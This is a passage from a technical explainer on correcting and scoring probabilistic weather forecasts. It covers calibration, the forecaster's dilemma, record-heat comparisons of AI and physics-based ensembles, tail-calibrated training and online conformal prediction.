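Constant bias and exaggerated swings don't affect ρ, the correlation between forecasts and observations, so regression can remove them. Making the model 5°C warmer and doubling its departures from normal would leave the corrected forecast unchanged. This is why correction can turn a forecast that does worse than climatology into one that does better. An unbiased raw forecast that varies as much as the observations has an average squared error of 2(1 − ρ)σ², where σ² is the variance of the observations.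 At ρ = 0.3 this is 1.4σ², 40% worse than always forecasting the climatological mean. Regression lowers it to 0.91σ², 9% better than climatology, without adding any information.

Tippett shows the same limit in the seasonal forecasts for the region around India, which were almost always too warm. Measuring each summer's forecast against the model's own average removed most of that error and made the rank histogram much flatter. But subtracting a constant can't change a correlation, so the correlation between the ensemble average and the observations stayed at 0.46. At that correlation, the best distribution is only 11% narrower than climatology. The record covers about 25 summers, so the correlation is uncertain.

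### A storm that the run missed

Suppose a run keeps a storm out at sea and forecasts a dry day on the coast. In the archive, more than 20 mm of rain followed 4 of 100 similar dry forecasts. The corrected forecast therefore gives a 4% chance of that much rain on all 100 days, including the four when it fell. This probability is calibrated and more useful than simply forecasting a dry day. But a correction based only on the dry forecast could not have raised the probability on those four days without also raising it on the other 96.

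A new predictor could help distinguish the stormy days from the others. Suppose the pressure at an offshore buoy had fallen sharply on ten of the 100 days, including three of the four with storms. The forecaster could then give a 30% chance of a storm on those ten days and about 1% on the other 90. The forecasts would still average 4%, but they would be much higher on most of the stormy days.

The value of a new predictor depends on how much it duplicates the forecast. If a forecast has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and σ is 5°C, the forecast alone gives a standard deviation of 4.33°C. Adding a second predictor that has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome lowers this to 4.06°C if the two predictors are uncorrelated with each other. If their correlation with each other is 0.6, the second predictor adds nothing, because all its information about the outcome is already in the forecast.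 Recent observations, such as those in PBC, may partly duplicate a forecast because the model started from an analysis that used them.

A second model can add information in the same way. Tippett averaged the forecasts of two seasonal models whose correlations with the observations were 0.68 and 0.70, and the average had a correlation of 0.72. That would make the best distribution about 3% narrower than with the better model alone.

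The amount of information in a forecast also changes with the weather. ECMWF noted especially high skill in the Quest during an El Niño–Southern Oscillation event, a slow change in the tropical Pacific that affects weather elsewhere for months. A single correlation for the whole archive averages such periods with the rest, so it understates how informative the forecasts are at some times and overstates it at others.

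### Why correction doesn't reorder the cases

Many corrections of a single forecast value are monotone, meaning that a higher original value never gives a lower corrected one. A bias correction and a regression with a positive slope are both monotone, and EasyUQ is monotone by design. A monotone correction can't improve how the forecasts rank the cases.

For example, five nights have forecast lows of −1, 1, 2, 4 and 6°C, and frost occurs on the first and third. A correction converts these forecasts into frost probabilities of 70%, 40%, 25%, 8% and 1%. The probability of frost still falls as the forecast low rises.

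We can measure how good this ranking is by pairing each frost night with each frost-free night, which gives six pairs. In five of them the frost night had the colder forecast, and in the same five it has the higher frost probability. This share, five sixths, is the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well forecasts separate events from non-events. A strictly monotone correction leaves this area unchanged. Isotonic regression may give neighbouring cases the same probability, which creates ties but never reverses the order.

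A correction can change the ranking of forecasts if it uses another predictor besides the forecast value. Suppose the model forecasts 2°C in a valley where it is usually 3°C too warm, and 1°C on a hillside where it is usually right. The hillside is colder in the raw forecasts, but a correction that also uses location gives −1°C in the valley and 1°C on the hillside, which reverses the order.

### Right on average, wrong on both nights

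A forecast can pass a calibration test and still have a large error that a better predictor would remove. Pooling the orchard's settled and unsettled nights gives every 2°C forecast a frost probability of 13.8%. That is right on average, but it is six times the correct figure on settled nights and little more than half of it on unsettled ones.

With the pooled figure, the grower with a cost–loss ratio of 0.1 heats every time and pays 1,000 a night instead of 614. Pooling can also lead to too little protection. For a grower who pays 2,000 for heating, the cut-off is 20%, so with the pooled forecast this grower never heats, at an average cost of 1,376. With the separate probabilities, the same grower would heat only on unsettled nights, at an average cost of 1,114.

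A forecaster can find the fault only by checking calibration separately for different conditions, such as high and low pressure. Correcting the fault requires a predictor that distinguishes the two kinds of night. Adding more nights from the same archive would only make the estimate of 13.8% more precise.

Step 2 of PBC has the same weakness, because it subtracts the same number of percentage points from every forecast for a given place, boundary and time of year. Suppose the wind is westerly half the time, and an ensemble overstates the chance of a cold week by 20 points when it is but is right otherwise. Subtracting 10 points makes the forecasts right on average, but leaves them 10 points too high in westerly weather and 10 points too low the rest of the time.

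### When the target is wrong

Statistical correction brings forecasts closer to the observations used to train it, including any errors in those observations. If wind carries a fifth of the rain past a gauge, the gauge will record 8 mm when 10 mm falls, and a model that correctly forecasts 10 mm will appear 25% too wet. A correction trained on that gauge will lower the forecast to 8 mm. This makes the forecast worse, but tests against the same gauge will show an improvement.

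Random measurement errors widen the spread of the readings. If the true temperature has a standard deviation of 1.5°C around the forecast and the thermometer adds an independent error of 0.5°C, the readings have a standard deviation of 1.58°C. A distribution fitted to these readings describes the next reading but is slightly too wide for the true temperature.

Guan and colleagues trained PBC on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with short forecasts from ECMWF's own model. ERA5 may therefore share some errors with the ensemble they were correcting, and a correction trained on ERA5 can't learn to remove those. The Quest scores forecasts against a version of ERA5 that is available sooner. The MicroEnsemble team tried to reproduce the official scoring data from public sources, but according to ECMWF's page for the team, the results always differed by a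 significant margin. If a method's training data differ systematically from the scoring data, a method that matches its training data perfectly will still be biased in the competition.

Radar has a similar problem where mountains block the beam. In those areas, the US rainfall analysis that Hamill used as the target for the hourly rain network relies more on the forecast of another weather model, the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh. If that model forecasts too much rain over a mountain range, the network may learn to do the same.

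The analysis gives each point a quality rating from 0 to 1. For training, Hamill excluded only points rated 0.01 or lower, because a stricter limit such as 0.5 would have removed much of the data from the western United States. For testing, Hamill raised the limit to 0.5. The stricter limit makes the published scores more trustworthy, but it excludes many of the mountain locations where the network is most likely to have learned the other model's errors.

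## What happens with rare events, new model versions and a changing climate?

Statistical correction works only to the extent that future forecasts and weather resemble those in the archive. It is less reliable for rare weather because the archive holds few or no examples. A model upgrade can make years of stored errors out of date immediately, and a warming climate makes them out of date gradually.

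### Too few cases to learn from

An event with a 1% chance each day happens about seven times in two years. If the days were independent, a frequency estimated from seven cases would have a standard error of about 37% of its value. The true uncertainty is usually larger, because a single cold spell can account for four of the seven cases. An event with a 0.1% daily chance has a 48% chance of not happening in two years.

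Isotonic regression gives no probability to values beyond the outcomes in its archive. In an unchanging climate, the hottest day of any three years is equally likely to fall in each of them. So with a two-year archive, there is a one-in-three chance that the next year brings a day hotter than any on record, and the method will have given that temperature a probability of zero. Vannitsem and colleagues describe the same limit in quantile regression forests, which combine many decision trees. Fitting a standard distribution to the forest's output avoids this limit but requires assuming a shape for the tail.

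A network can issue values outside the range of its training data, but its correction for them is an extrapolation. Landry and colleagues' test data included such a case, the cold in Texas from 12 to 17 February 2021, which lay outside the range of the two years on which they trained their networks. They sorted the two-day forecasts by how cold or warm the model's own forecast was for each station. Within a season, every method did worse when that forecast was very low or very high. The networks' advantage over the simple baseline fell most sharply for the coldest winter forecasts, a disproportionate number of which came from those six days.

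### The forecaster's dilemma

Landry and colleagues sorted the days by the forecast. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that sorting by the outcome instead, for example by judging forecasts only on the days when extreme cold came, can give the worst forecaster the best score.

In their simulation of 10,000 cases, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part μ, with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and issues N(μ, 2/3). The climatological forecaster always issues N(0, 1). The extremist always adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast. An extreme is an outcome above 1.64, which happens 5% of the time.

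| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, extreme cases only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Climatological | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores better on extreme cases because extremes are partly due to chance. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's mean averages only 0.67, since the rest came from the unpredictable part. The extremist's mean averages 3.17, which is closer. The extremist's forecasts are far too high on ordinary days, but a score restricted to extremes leaves those days out. Under such a score, the best strategy is to forecast an extreme as certain every day, with no probability below the threshold.

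The effect depends on how predictable the weather is. When Lerch and colleagues made the unpredictable part small, the restricted scores ranked the forecasters correctly. The restricted scores are therefore more likely to misrank ten-day forecasts than forecasts for tomorrow.

The remedy is to score every day but count only the thresholds that matter. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this:

∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, taken over z ≥ r,

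where r is the lowest threshold of interest. On an ordinary day, the forecaster pays for any probability placed above r, so exaggeration is expensive. The score is proper, and in the last column of the table it puts the extremist last by a wide margin.

The score has its own weakness when the data are short. One year of data, for example, can't show which forecaster better predicts a hundred-year flood. If no outcome in the test period exceeds r, the score measures only how much probability each forecast put above r, and the forecast with the thinnest tail scores best. Lerch and colleagues tested this with samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution. As they raised the threshold, significance tests stopped favouring the better forecast and increasingly favoured one with too light a tail.

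### Record heat in 2022

The same problem affects a dispute about AI weather models. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in April 2026 that physics-based models forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models do. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, answered in October that the comparison was mostly between single forecasts of different kinds. A deterministic AI model trained on squared error forecasts the mean of the possible outcomes, so it understates extremes. ECMWF's single high-resolution run is one possible outcome, and it can be too high or too low. That run was above the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of the cases when records occurred. It therefore had smaller errors on those days without being the better forecast overall.

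Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles instead. They used temperature forecasts for 2022, from 12 to 120 hours ahead, on a grid of about 350,000 cells covering all land areas. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same cell, calendar month and hour. They set these thresholds in advance and scored every day, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma. The AI ensembles were WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, and WeatherNext 2. The physics-based one was ECMWF's, both raw and after a regression correction fitted at each cell to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The table is for forecasts three days ahead, except for the share of missed records, which covers all lead times.

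| Ensemble | CRPS improvement on raw ECMWF, all days | Brier score improvement, records | Records above every member | Observed records per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | | | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

The raw physics-based ensemble gave records too little probability, and 48% more of them occurred than it implied. After correction, it missed as few records as the AI ensembles did, but partly because it forecast about 39% more records than occurred. Its Brier score was therefore worse than theirs, a difference that counting only missed records would not reveal.

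The choice of observations matters much more for records than for ordinary weather. The main results use ECMWF's operational analyses as the truth, which gives 795,818 record cases in 2022. The ERA5 reconstruction has 622,799, and only 317,268 are in both. When scored against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost most of their lead, and ECMWF's raw ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. By contrast, another version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, beat ECMWF's ensemble when scored against ERA5 but came last when scored against the analyses.

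The AI ensembles again did better when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither operational AI model had trained directly. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen by 7% and 16%. But 50–52% of records exceeded every AI member, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The forecasts were for grid cells and included no correction for the stations.

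The 1979–2017 baseline is also the period on which AI weather models usually train, so these models can put useful probability on temperatures beyond a place's own record. This is plausible because a temperature that is new for one grid cell in March may be common there in April or a few hundred kilometres south. The study doesn't test heat beyond anything in the global record. It covers one year and one variable, and ECMWF has since refined its ensemble's grid. Temperature is also the easiest case, since it varies smoothly and provides many records to count. Wessel and colleagues leave the question open for cyclones and extreme rain.

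### Training for the tail

When a network is trained on the ordinary CRPS, its calibration in the tail can depend on its random starting weights. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, trained the same network 100 times, from different starting weights, to forecast wind three days ahead at 124 UK stations. All 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS and nearly flat PIT histograms. But for winds above 12.5 m/s, some were reasonably well calibrated and others were badly miscalibrated. A service that trained one network and checked only its CRPS and PIT histogram wouldn't know whether its forecasts of strong winds were well calibrated.

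They define calibration above a threshold t by two conditions. The stated chances of exceeding t must average out to the observed frequency, and when the outcome does exceed t, the part of the distribution above t must have the right shape. To check the shape, they calculate

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

for each outcome y above t. If a forecast gives a 10% chance of more than 12.5 m/s and a 2% chance of more than 15 m/s, a wind of 15 m/s gives 0.8. Over many windy days, a histogram of these values should be flat.

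A forecaster who issues the true distribution passes the second condition, even though it uses only days with extreme outcomes. Under a score restricted to such days, the same forecaster loses, which is the forecaster's dilemma. The first condition detects exaggeration, such as that of Lerch's extremist, who gives an average probability of 80% to an event that happens 5% of the time. Wessel and colleagues also tried a penalty based on the second condition alone. The histograms became flatter, but every other measure became much worse, and they compare this result to the forecaster's dilemma.

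They tried two additions to the CRPS during training: a penalty for failing the two conditions, and the threshold-weighted CRPS. The table shows the effect of each on new data, compared with training on the CRPS alone. The figures for the two kinds of network are based on averages over 100 versions.

| Method | Added in training | CRPS | Calibration error, all winds | Calibration error, strong winds |
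|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (EMOS) | Penalty | 4.77% worse | 187% larger | 65% smaller |
| Regression (EMOS) | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.09% worse | 14% larger | 45% smaller |
| Distributional regression network | Penalty | 0.12% worse | 16% larger | 2% smaller |
| Distributional regression network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.11% worse | 10% smaller | 49% smaller |
| Generative network | Penalty | 0.98% worse | 42% larger | 57% smaller |
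| Generative network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.15% worse | 1% smaller | 49% smaller |

The 187% is less alarming than it looks because the regression was already well calibrated for ordinary winds. In absolute terms, the gain for strong winds was larger than the loss. The threshold-weighted CRPS still gave most of the benefit with a much smaller loss, and it is a proper score, so it looks like the better default. Neither addition provides more storm data for training. About 2.5% of cases exceed the 12.5 m/s threshold, and Wessel and colleagues say that a shortage of data kept them from setting it higher.

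Wessel and Allen correct the trained model's distributions without changing the model, using a method they call outcome-conditional recalibration. It divides the possible outcomes into ranges and, within each range, reshapes the forecast CDF using past cases whose outcomes fell there. It then rescales the probabilities of the ranges so that, on average, they match the observed frequencies.

The tests of the method used benchmark datasets and hourly electricity prices in Germany, but not weather. Prices were negative in 1.9% of hours from 2015 to 2020. For those hours, the method cut the calibration error from 0.061 to 0.005, while a standard recalibration of the whole distribution gave an error of 0.064. The average CRPS rose from 2.65 to 2.70 euros per megawatt-hour.

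The rescaling step protects this method from the dilemma because it would scale an exaggerated chance of an extreme back down. But this protection holds only on average, so the calibration check still needs a proper score alongside it, and here that score became about 2% worse. Scarce data would also be a problem for daily weather. Wessel and Allen refit the correction each week on the previous 182 days. At a rate of 1.9%, that window would contain about 83 hours of negative prices, but only about two cases of a one-in-a-hundred-day frost.

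### New model versions and a warmer climate

An upgrade that improves a weather model can make its corrected forecasts worse. In the earlier example of a model that is 1°C too warm, the correction turns a forecast of 2°C into N(1, 2²), which gives a 31% chance of frost. If an upgrade removes the warm bias, the right distribution is N(2, 2²) and the chance is 16%, but the old correction still gives 31%. A grower who heats when the chance of frost reaches 20% will then heat on nights when the expected savings don't cover the cost.

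The most direct remedy is to make reforecasts with the new version, which supply years of errors from one model, including some rare events. But twenty years of daily reforecasts take about 7,300 runs, and Vannitsem and colleagues noted in 2020 that a centre has to weigh them against other uses of the same computers, such as a finer grid. AI models need much less computing for each run, but their forecasts for the years they trained on will be more accurate than their forecasts of the future, so a correction based on those years would make the distributions too narrow.

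A rolling training window, like the 40-day one that Gneiting and colleagues used for air pressure, needs no extra model runs, and the old version's errors gradually drop out of it. In the example, the correction is still wrong by half a degree 20 days after the upgrade and is right after 40. Vannitsem and colleagues say such temporary declines are common after upgrades. The short window is a bigger problem for rare events, because an event that happens on one day in a hundred occurs on average only 0.4 times in 40 days.

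For rare events, it can be better to keep forecasts from an older model version, even though their errors differ from those of the new one. The forecaster can add the model version as a predictor, so that the method estimates what changed between versions and uses all the data for what stayed the same. The Canadian model switched to a finer grid partway through the training data used by Landry and colleagues. They kept the six months of forecasts from before the switch, because leaving them out made their networks perform slightly worse on held-out cases.

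A small rise in average temperature can greatly change how often extremes occur. Suppose a place's daily temperatures at one time of year are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4°C. If they all rise by 1°C, heat that used to occur on 1% of days occurs on 1.9%, and cold that used to occur on 1% occurs on 0.5%. A climatology based on past decades would be wrong by a factor of about two in both tails. A correction based on the model's forecast should be less affected, because the model starts from current observations and already forecasts the warmer days. But more of those forecasts will be higher than any in the archive, so there will be no past forecasts that high from which to estimate the correction.

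### Corrections that update every day

Asch and colleagues proposed a remedy in June 2026 that doesn't assume a stable archive. They first checked how often outcomes from 2022 to 2024 fell within the intervals of three ensembles: GenCast, ECMWF's AIFS ENS, and NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with machine learning. Most intervals for temperature and rain were too narrow, though NeuralGCM's rain intervals were sometimes too wide. The failures were regional, so a global average can hide them. GenCast's temperature intervals were poor over the Andes and India, and those of AIFS ENS were poor over central Africa.

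Their correction, online conformal prediction, widens both ends of an interval by a padding c and adjusts c as outcomes arrive. For 90% intervals,

new c = old c + η × (m − 0.1),

where m is 1 if the latest outcome fell outside its interval and 0 if it fell inside. With a step η of 0.1°C, a miss adds 0.09°C to each side and a hit removes 0.01°C. One miss balances nine hits, so c settles only when about one outcome in ten is a miss. If an upgrade makes the intervals too narrow, the misses become more frequent and c grows until they are rare enough again.

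The guarantee follows from adding up these steps. Suppose the outcomes and the ends of the original intervals always lie within a range of width b. After T forecasts with a lead time of τ days, the share of misses differs from 10% by at most

(b + τη) / (ηT).

This limit holds whatever the order of the outcomes, so unlike basic conformal prediction, it still applies across seasons, trends and new model versions. But it is loose. With a range of 60°C, a step of 0.1°C and a lead time of five days, the limit takes about 17 years of daily forecasts to fall to 10 percentage points. In practice, Asch and colleagues came within one percentage point of the target coverage in days, using a variant that adjusts the interval's probability level rather than its width in degrees and starting it with a year of past errors. The CRPS hardly changed, so the better coverage didn't come from needlessly wide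 intervals.

None of this guarantees coverage on a particular day. Intervals that were infinitely wide on nine days out of ten and empty on the tenth would also have 90% coverage. The correction is also slow to react to a sudden change. With five-day forecasts, a miss on the first day of a heatwave can affect the forecast for the sixth day at the earliest, so a heatwave of five days or less ends before the correction responds. Because the padding is the same on both sides, it can widen an interval that is centred too low but can't move it up.

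Asch and colleagues also looked at days when the outcome exceeded the local 95th percentile. The original intervals did worse on those days than overall. Correction helped with extreme temperatures but left a gap, and it made little difference for extreme rain. Part of that gap would remain even with perfect forecasts, because choosing days by their outcome favours days when the forecast was too low. In Lerch's simulation, the perfect forecaster's 90% intervals contain only about half of the outcomes above the 95th percentile. If the correlation between the forecast mean and the outcome were 0.9, they would contain about 80%. Coverage below 90% on extreme days is therefore not in itself a fault, and raising it to 90% would make the intervals too wide on other days.

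Some of GenCast's failures may also come from the choice of observations. Asch and colleagues compared forecasts from the operational version with ERA5. In the record-heat study, Wessel and colleagues found that the operational AI models lost most of their advantage in the mountains when they were judged against ERA5, because ECMWF's analyses show mountain temperatures in more detail. Poor coverage over the Andes could partly reflect that mismatch. Online conformal prediction would still widen the intervals there, because it responds to misses in the same way whatever their cause.
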